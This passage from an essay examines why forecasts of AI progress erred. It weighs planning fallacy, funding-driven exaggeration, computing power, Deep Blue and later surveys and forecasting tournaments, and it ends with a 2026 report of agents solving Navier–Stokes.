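| Simon on a computer chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4.0 |
| Simon on machines doing any human work (1960) | 20 years | At least 66 years | At least 3.3 |
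| Median answer to Michie's survey (1972) | 50 years | At least 54 years | At least 1.1 |

Simon's errors are slightly larger than those of two of the most notorious building projects of the twentieth century. The typical researcher in Michie's survey has so far done better than the students. So AI stands out mainly for its leaders' errors, and even that comparison is between famous failures in both fields.

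Ordinary planning error would still leave much of the overoptimism unexplained. If Simon had underestimated by the same proportion as the psychology students, his twenty years would have become about 33, and machines would have been doing any human work by 1993. He was wrong by at least another 33 years, which could be due to limited understanding, exaggeration, or the lack of any earlier machine to compare with.

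### "Ever-increasing exaggeration"

In 2003, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed bad forecasts on optimism in the *Harvard Business Review*, and Flyvbjerg replied there that people often "cook" forecasts deliberately to get their projects started. Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that a consultant once asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

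Flyvbjerg thought the consistency of the overruns was a sign of deceit, since honest experts would have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn so reliably. After further discussion, and after Kahneman interviewed officials who planned infrastructure around New York, he and Flyvbjerg agreed that honest optimism is nearly always present and that deliberate misstatement becomes more important as the money and political pressure increase.

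By that rule, the optimism in the Dartmouth proposal was probably sincere, because the sum requested was modest. Strategic promises are more likely in the much larger Strategic Computing Initiative. But the rule was drawn from infrastructure projects, and even a small grant matters a lot to someone who has no other.

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, admitted that AI researchers exaggerated for money. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", as Muehlhauser quotes him. Competition explains why researchers would feel locked in. If one laboratory promises a translation machine in ten years, a rival that honestly says thirty will probably lose the grant, and the next applicant may have to promise eight. Sociologists who study technological expectations similarly argue that promises attract money and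 allies and then commit people to trying to fulfil them.

However, Winston did not say which years he meant, and his account does not fit the dated forecasts very well. After American military funding for AI fell in the early 1970s, when exaggeration should have been most tempting, researchers made fewer bold public forecasts of human-level AI. Perhaps they exaggerated in grant applications instead, where they could promise something more specific than human-level AI.

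Publicity distorts other fields too, including fusion. In a promotional video, the US Energy Department credited its Livermore laboratory with the first fusion reaction to yield more energy than it took to start. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objects that this leaves out the energy needed to make the laser beams, and that the output was only about 1% of the input when that energy is counted. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), the physicist John Holdren describes a "long cycle of overoptimism" and worries that investors who expect early returns will lock the field into technical dead ends.

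### What people say in public

If the need for money causes the optimism, researchers should be more optimistic in public than in surveys. The early evidence fits this, since Simon and Minsky gave much earlier dates than the typical answer to Michie's survey. But the survey came five years after Minsky's forecast and twelve after Simon's, so researchers also had more failures to learn from. AI Impacts found that volunteered forecasts were about a decade earlier than survey answers, and this finding does not depend on that one comparison.

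The same gap appears among today's company leaders. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers need, declared that AGI had arrived. His announcement came about two decades before the even-odds date from the 2023 survey of researchers. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, though, because AI improved enormously in the three years between the survey and his announcement.

In fusion, predicted dates follow the forecasters' interests fairly closely. Three out of four companies expect fusion electricity in the 2030s, according to Takeda and colleagues, and the British government plans a plant by 2040. Holdren, who gave up his fusion consulting posts in 1994, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. But he says he has not followed the field closely since 2017, and a commercial reactor is a harder goal than a first plant.

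None of these comparisons can separate exaggeration from self-selection. Someone who sincerely expects fusion in ten years is more likely to found a fusion company than someone who expects it in fifty. Detecting exaggeration would require the same person's forecast in both settings.

### AI before the forecaster's death

Another suggested motive is the hope of avoiding death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. He called this the "Maes–Garreau law" after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced the idea.

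Armstrong and Sotala's data count against the law. Only about a fifth of the forecasts they could test put AI near the forecaster's expected death, and some would do so by chance. The sample should also have favoured the law, because many of the forecasts came from futurists who discussed transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits.

A looser version is only that people predict AI at some point within their lifetimes. This is harder to test, because any healthy forty-year-old who says "twenty years" fits it, whatever the reason for the number. Minsky's 1961 remark about "our lifetime" fits it too. A wish to live to see AI may have influenced some forecasters, but there is no evidence in the data that it was a main cause of the optimism.

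### Whether ignorance lies behind the other causes

A defender of the limited-understanding explanation can reply that the planning fallacy often results from ignorance, because planners count only the steps they know about. On this view, AI researchers committed the planning fallacy on an unusual scale because they were unaware of an unusual amount of the work.

That explanation is plausible for AI, but it doesn't fit the students well. They knew how to write a thesis and remembered being late before, but did not use that information. AI researchers in 1960 had no comparable record to draw on. By the 1980s they had one, and most had stopped predicting human-level AI soon. Builders of very large projects, however, have gone over budget for 70 years without improving. If AI researchers did learn from failure, their early forecasts look more like honest ignorance than like the builders' habitual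 underestimates, although sponsors may also have stopped rewarding bold dates.

A similar reply applies to exaggeration, which works only if the audience can't check it. A sponsor who doubts a bridge-builder's estimate can hire another engineer, but nobody in 1960 could have checked Simon's twenty-year forecast. This helps to explain why AI attracted large promises. But the sponsor's ignorance is enough to explain those promises, and sponsors can be ignorant of things that specialists understand well. Sponsors sometimes also prefer not to check. The architect Jean Nouvel told an interviewer that French public buildings often start with a budget chosen because it is politically acceptable. According to the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that nothing would ever get built if people knew the real costs and difficulties in advance.

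Competition can also make forecasts too optimistic when nobody knows the right answer, even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose that a machine will take 40 years to build, and that five unbiased groups estimate 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years. Their average is right, but if the sponsor funds whoever promises the earliest date, the funded group will be 20 years too optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse, and the Oxford study cites research that uses it to explain cities' decisions to host the Olympics.

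The size of the error depends on how well people understand the problem. If the five groups had known enough to estimate 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 years, the same sponsor would have chosen a forecast only 2 years too early. So limited understanding and competition for money both contribute to the error here. When people understand a problem poorly, their honest estimates vary more, and sponsors choose the early ones. This selection would also explain why the leaders of AI, who had won the grants and ran the laboratories, were more optimistic than the researchers Michie surveyed.

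### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts do make some different predictions about who is optimistic and when:

| Observation | If forecasters didn't know how hard the work was | If they neglected past delays to their own projects | If they exaggerated for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts | As early as public ones | As early as public ones | Later than public ones |
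| Forecasts by informed people with no project or funding at stake | Just as early | Later | Later |
| Bold forecasts that would soon fail in public | Common | Common | Rare |

There is little evidence of what researchers predicted in private. McCarthy's admission that Dartmouth had disappointed him suggests that he believed his early hopes, but he made it fifty years later. Winston's remark suggests the opposite. Historians could compare what Simon's generation wrote in grant applications with what they wrote to friends.

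Forecasts by people with nothing to gain from optimism mostly support limited understanding as the explanation. Good had no AI laboratory to fund, and his forecasts of 1959 and 1962 were as bold as Simon's. In Armstrong's corrected figures, futurists chose dates 10 to 25 years away nearly as often as AGI researchers did. Most futurists were not building AI, but they can gain attention and readers by predicting an early date. Other AI researchers chose such dates much less often, so people who work on general intelligence seem especially optimistic about it, as the planning fallacy predicts. Takeda told Gizmodo that the Japanese public shares the experts' optimism about fusion, but the public may have picked it up from fusion companies.

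Simon's shortest forecasts are good evidence that he was sincere, because someone who exaggerates for money has reason to avoid dates that will soon embarrass him. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, when he would be 51 and a failed forecast could still hurt his career. Gelernter set a deadline of only three years for his theorem-proving machines.

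## Computing power and the size of the problem

A sincere forecaster with a sound method can still be wrong by decades if computers are too slow to run it. Some researchers think AI's pioneers had workable ideas but far too little computing power. Others think the amount of calculation needed grows so fast as problems get larger that extra power hardly helps. On either view, progress was slow because AI takes an enormous amount of calculation, and a better understanding of intelligence might not have sped it up much.

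### Thirty moves per turn

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves to choose from. A program that examines every move and every reply must consider 30 × 30 = 900 positions after two turns, one by each player. After ten turns it must consider

$$30^{10} \approx 590 \text{ trillion}.$$

This multiplication of possibilities is called the combinatorial explosion, and it makes methods that work on small cases fail on larger ones. Each extra turn multiplies the work by 30, so a computer that is 900 times faster can search only two turns further ahead in the same time.

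The *Lighthill Report* (1973) singled out "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of AI's disappointments. In theorem-proving programs, Lighthill wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled out the advantages of faster computers. Programs that learned to recognise words from different speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Winograd's SHRDLU needed a large computer just to converse slowly about blocks on a table, and Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject.

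Lighthill had spent only two months studying the field, but his main forecast was good. Scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. He sided with those who thought general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000. He refused to speculate about anything later.

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to Lighthill, objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduces it, such as a rule for ignoring unpromising moves. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

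Researchers could know about the combinatorial explosion and still badly misjudge its size. Suppose a heuristic leaves 10 moves worth examining at each turn, but its inventor believes it leaves 5. After three turns, she expects 125 positions and gets 1,000. A computer handles 1,000 easily, so tests on small problems would give her little warning of trouble on larger ones. After ten turns, she expects about 10 million positions and gets 10 billion.

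McCarthy also described how some of the failed predictions came about. Every now and then, he wrote, somebody invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once the machine had the relevant knowledge. Belief in two such schemes, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program General Problem Solver and the later PLANNER, had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. McCarthy added that the predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as general as their inventors thought. This is unusually direct support for the limited-understanding explanation, because an insider was blaming failed forecasts on mistaken theories of problem solving, though he named no particular forecasts.

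The researchers of the 1950s also had no theory of which problems are hard for computers. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) traces the study of computational complexity to papers by Stephen Cook in 1971 and Richard Karp in 1972. Cook and Karp identified a large family of problems, now called NP-complete, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but has no known quick way of finding one in every case. The family includes many scheduling and routing problems. According to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022), researchers had commonly assumed that faster hardware and more memory would be enough to move from small problems to large ones, and complexity theory showed that they were wrong.

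That theory would have been a useful warning to Simon in 1957, but he could not have used it to work out when his predictions would come true. It mostly describes the worst cases of a problem, and the cases people care about may be much easier. It is also a theory of computation rather than intelligence, so not having it is a different kind of ignorance from the one Mitchell describes.

### The chess forecast

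Chess is a good test of whether unclear concepts caused the overoptimism, because everyone agreed on the rules and on what counts as winning. Even with this clearly defined goal, Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years was off by three decades. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

Lighthill reported that the best chess programs of the early 1970s played like experienced English club players. McCarthy replied that he would lose a £250 bet if they were no better by 1978. He lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program that year. McCarthy thought master-level play would take more than better searching. Programs would have to recognise patterns that correspond to "chess ideas", such as how a rook and an advanced pawn can work together.

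Deep Blue relied on search much more than McCarthy had expected. It examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for an average tournament move. That is enough to cover all possible moves for seven turns but not for eight. Deep Blue could look further ahead because it did not examine every possibility. If one reply shows that a move is bad, a program can skip the other replies. Programmers knew this shortcut by the early 1960s. When a program happens to try the best moves first, the shortcut reduces a ten-turn search from 590 trillion final positions to about 49 million.

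*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in BYTE magazine, reports that the project's machines had become 4,000 times faster since 1985. That increase would have let them look fewer than three turns further ahead without shortcuts, and almost five with ideal shortcuts.

Speed only partly explains Deep Blue's victory. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, also credit a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function, which scores positions by features such as the safety of the king. They made the program search further along lines of play that looked critical. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) calls the speed of the chips "secondary", though still important. The machine had 480 chips, each of which searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

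With hindsight, a rough calculation gives about the right date for a machine to become world chess champion. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein at IBM examined some 2,400 lines of play in eight minutes, or five a second. Deep Blue was about 40 million times faster, which is roughly 25 doublings. If computers double in speed every eighteen months to two years, 25 doublings take 38 to 50 years, which puts the date between 1995 and 2007.

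Simon could not have done this calculation in 1957, because nobody knew how many positions a machine had to examine to beat a champion, and Gordon Moore did not publish his observation about the steady improvement of computer chips until 1965. Simon also expected a program to choose its moves selectively, somewhat as people do, so he would probably have thought the number of positions unimportant.

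Chess therefore counts against the idea that researchers were overoptimistic because their goals were vague. Simon and McCarthy both knew exactly what winning meant but misjudged how a machine would do it, so chess does not show that they understood what good play requires.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, makes the best-known argument for the importance of computing power. He argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have been the most effective in AI, "by a large margin". He considers search and learning the two most important of these methods.

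He describes a repeated pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then slows and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and much more computation. In speech recognition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but later discarded them for neural networks. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, and succeeded only when they combined search with programs that learned by playing against themselves.

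If Sutton is right, trying to understand intelligence was sometimes part of the problem. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build methods that can discover this complexity instead of describing it themselves. A field that followed his advice could produce intelligent machines without the scientific account of intelligence that Mitchell thinks it needs.

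However, Sutton's examples also show that researchers misunderstood intelligence. He says they built systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked, and that this approach failed. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments would lead us to expect roughly that result. The researchers might have done better if they had had a correct theory of the mind, or had known that they lacked one.

Sutton's account of chess is also too simple. He credits "massive, deep search" and treats human knowledge of the game as the losing approach, but Deep Blue's evaluation function was full of such knowledge. Even modern neural networks for vision include some human design. As Sutton notes, their designers build in convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image.

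The strongest evidence for his view is how much calculation the successful methods need. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. An IBM 704, the machine that Minsky discussed in 1961, could do about 12,000 a second, so it would have needed some 800 billion years. Even with the complete design of GPT-3 and all its training text, the pioneers could not have built it.

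But this explains why the work took so long, not why anybody expected it to be quick. Sutton writes that most researchers have worked as if the computing power available to them would stay the same. A researcher who assumed that and knew how much power intelligence needs would have been far too pessimistic. The Dartmouth proposal and Minsky's remark about the 704 suggest that the early optimists instead thought a machine like theirs was nearly powerful enough.

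### Forecasts based on hardware

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He began with the retina, the part of the eye that detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. Based on computer vision programs, he estimated that a machine would need about a billion calculations a second to do the same job. The brain is much larger, so he multiplied by about 10,000 and got 10 trillion calculations a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

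On this view, early AI failed mainly because researchers were trying to produce human behaviour on machines with the computing power of an insect's brain. In a 1998 article, Moravec added that the computers available to AI programs hardly got faster between the 1960s and 1990, because researchers had moved to cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. That would explain why decades of general progress in computing helped AI so little.

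Moravec's hardware forecast was a little too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of the required speed for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Neither machine had humanlike intelligence. Either Moravec had underestimated the brain's computing power, or researchers still lacked the methods and data to use the hardware. By 1998 he had already raised his estimate tenfold.

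Other forecasters used similar reasoning. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10,000 trillion calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's first figure, and has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Legg has said that Kurzweil's argument about the growth of computing power influenced him. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a machine rather than to run one. Her forecast was for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

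| Forecaster | Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | Computing power of a brain for $10 million by 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Both arrived early, without a humanlike mind |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI by 2029 | Not yet due |
| Legg (2008) | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s | Roughly right for many mental tasks, too early for physical work |
| Cotra (2020) | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Not yet due; she moved the date to about 2040 in 2022 |

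Kurzweil and Legg have done much better than Simon. Machines in 2026 do research mathematics and much professional work on computers, though they cannot do every job. A forecast made two or three decades ago would be impressive even if it were wrong by a few years. Both men relied on a trend in hardware and a rough comparison with the brain, without an accepted theory of intelligence.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's record is less impressive than it looks, because people remember the forecasters who turned out to be nearly right. Both also had decades of data on the growth of computing power that Simon lacked. If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times higher than Moravec's, at least one of them was badly wrong about the computing power required. Small differences in the assumed speed of progress can hide such an error, since a factor of a thousand is only about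 ten doublings.

Cotra's estimates show how uncertain the required amount of computation still was. Her lowest figure, $10^{24}$ operations, was based on what a brain might do while a person grows up, at $10^{15}$ operations a second for about $10^9$ seconds (32 years). Her highest, about $10^{41}$, was based on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. Training budgets that doubled every two years would take more than a century to grow from the first figure to the second. Cotra gave little weight to either extreme but could not rule them out.

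### A program too large to know

Mitchell's explanation assumes that a scientific account of intelligence is missing but could exist. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in 1988 that nobody may be able to have a complete one. Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, set out to estimate the size of the mind's program, supposing that the mind has one:

| Part of the mind | Estimated number of items |
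|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of particular events | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Patterns for seeing, hearing and moving | 600,000 |
| Total | About 3,000,000 |

Cherniak reached the figure for memories by assuming that people learn something new every waking minute for 70 years and forget nine-tenths of it. He allowed for a total of up to 10 million items. As a check, he calculated that the human cortex could devote about a million connections between neurons to each item, enough to store some 60 pages of text.

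Ten million items of 100 program statements each would make a program of a billion statements. Cherniak cited studies that found about one mistake per 100 statements even in properly tested software, so a program this size would have about ten million mistakes. Nobody could find them all by checking every combination. He imagined a computer that tests one combination of true and false beliefs in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it could not have finished checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency in this way.

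Cherniak thought that researchers made a general mistake, which he called "inattention to scale". They model a very small part of the mind and then assume that the same approach will work for all of it. "First steps abound, but few second steps", he wrote. Minsky had asserted in 1968 that a million elements of knowledge would be enough for a machine with very great intelligence. Cyc eventually held about 30 times as many statements and still fell short of what Lenat was hoping for. (An item in Cherniak's sense may be much larger than a statement in Cyc.)

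If the mind's program is that large and irregular, researchers who expected to write it by hand were bound to be disappointed. Cherniak argued that people could not fully understand such a program or establish that it was correct, but he did not claim to prove that it was impossible. He also left open that a much simpler program might produce equally intelligent behaviour. He joked that engineers would build increasingly successful AI while understanding less and less of how it worked. That is a fair description of language models, which have billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand or can fully interpret.

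Cherniak's argument therefore weakens the link between understanding a mind and building one. It also suggests that forecasters would have been more cautious if they had known how big the problem was, even without a complete theory of intelligence.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

A more extreme argument holds that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any present or future machine learning method to find a program that behaves like a person.

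They set her a very low standard. Her program only has to beat chance by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complicated. If 10 of 1,000 possible actions would be human-like in some situation, for example, a random choice would be right 1% of the time, and her program would have to do better than that.

The proof connects her task to a problem that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. A computer receives pairs of data and must decide whether some short program predicts the second item of each pair perfectly from the first, or whether no short program does appreciably better than guessing. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could solve this problem by applying the method to the pairs and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. No such method can therefore exist unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. Van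 Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in the proof. It requires a method that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate, while Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. Some artificial data, such as the output of a good secret code, is impossible to learn from in practice, but this does not show that human behaviour is equally hard to learn from.

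Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would prove that machines cannot learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would even prove that they cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A learning method also has built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data better than others, and a proof about human behaviour would probably have to rule out every useful tendency.

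He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and someone may yet find a better argument for intractability, but they would have to define "human-like" behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. So the lack of an exact account of intelligence hampers pessimists trying to prove that AI is impossible as well as optimists trying to predict when it will arrive.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, either a standard assumption about computation would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is out of reach in principle. The argument gives less reason to expect it soon, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

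### Whether a lack of computing power is a lack of understanding

Defenders of the limited-understanding explanation can reply that if intelligence needs a huge amount of computation and researchers didn't know it, they were ignorant of something important about intelligence.

The reply is right that slow computers make a forecast fail only if the forecaster doesn't allow for them. Simon greatly underestimated the work involved, so lack of computing power cannot replace ignorance as the explanation for his mistake.

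But only some of what he didn't know was about intelligence. To forecast a chess champion, he needed to know how many positions a machine must examine and how quickly computers would improve. The number of positions is a fact about chess, and engineers discovered it by building faster machines and playing them against strong opponents, without a theory of how grandmasters think. How quickly computers would improve depended on the electronics industry. If not knowing these things counts as limited understanding of intelligence, so does almost any ignorance that could delay an AI project, and the explanation becomes true by definition.

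The reply works better for seeing and for using language. The computation these abilities need depends on what they involve, much of which people overlooked because they see and speak without effort. Moravec based his estimate on what the retina does, a small part of the scientific account that the pioneers lacked. Someone in 1960 who knew that a retina does the work of a billion calculations a second, when a 704 managed about 12,000, would have had strong reason to doubt that machines could do any work a human can do by 1980.

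## Predictions that were too pessimistic

Many forecasts since 2016 have been too pessimistic, and AI reached the predicted milestones years early. AI researchers still had no agreed account of intelligence in 2016. If that lack made Simon's generation expect too much too soon, we might expect it to have had the same effect on their successors. The later forecasts are easier to score than Simon's because researchers had begun asking large groups about specific tasks.

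### Thirty-two tasks

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about human-level AI and 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. Respondents said how many years it would take until each task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and judged that AI had done ten by then.

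Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are. If forecasters give event $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for $N$ events is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives something an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. So on tasks due within a few years, they were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic.

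The researchers' score of 0.21 is no better than that of someone who gave every task the same 31% chance (ten out of 32), though that person would have had to know the total in advance. Levermore thinks his method was slightly unfair to the researchers, because he rounded their probabilities down. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. But writing and programming advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

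### A tournament with prizes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, to run a tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a spread of possible values, so Prieto could see where in the spread the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, the true value should fall above the middle of the spread about as often as below it.

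Prieto found no bias across the questions as a whole, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that some of these measures have much to do with AI. One of them ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Excluding those questions, the forecasters mainly underestimated what AI systems could do.

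The forecasts weren't very accurate in either direction. Despite the prize money, they were only slightly better than chance and worse than Metaculus forecasts on other subjects.

### Language models in 2022 and 2023

The errors became larger and more one-sided when language models improved. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, forecast scores on two difficult benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH of problems from high-school competitions. Cotra gave the results in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

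| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he believed that most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still. After this surprise, he forecast the July 2023 scores much more accurately, and both fell fairly near the middle of his predicted range.

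Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander compared the two sets of answers. By his count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six others, while those surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for nine tasks and too early for none. ChatGPT, released about three months after the 2022 survey, could do five of those nine tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also didn't expect a machine to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although one had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019.

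Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and pick much the same number whenever anyone asks. For something that arrives in 2023, a guess of "six years" looks prescient if made in 2016 and foolish if made in 2022. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. This pattern resembles the cluster of forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found around twenty years ahead. It also means that the good result of 2016 was probably partly luck.

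Some people who had thought hard about minds were also surprised by AI's progress. Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's former supervisor, had expected it to be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind". In 2023 he said its acceleration had caught him completely off guard.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (skilled general forecasters) tried to persuade each other. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Within months, OpenAI's chief executive said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. According to a reader who looked up the details, the experts had started with a much higher figure and lowered it after the discussion, which apparently made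 their forecast worse.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, known as LEAP. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The definition required a system to outperform a very good professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

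The most thorough comparison of these groups is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

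| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

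Todd's own forecasts in the table were above the average for the panel, so most other people missed by more.

One of Todd's comparisons needs a small correction. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Todd writes that most people expected systems to manage three-hour tasks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026, and that AI reached that level in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The result METR published on 8 May was 3.1 hours, which passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two with more than seven months of 2026 left.

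Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he reports his own failures and acknowledges that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Mathematics

The largest error concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each of the survey's 39 tasks. Their combined forecast gave this task a 50% chance of being feasible within 27 years, or by around 2050, which was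 longer than for any other task.

Grace surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that she kept the wording almost the same every year. Todd gives the median answer from December 2024 as about 2054. The expected date had moved later even though AI had improved for another year, but this figure and the earlier one may summarise the answers differently.

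On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth flow can sometimes "blow up", meaning that the equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and that a computer checked the proof in the programming language Lean.

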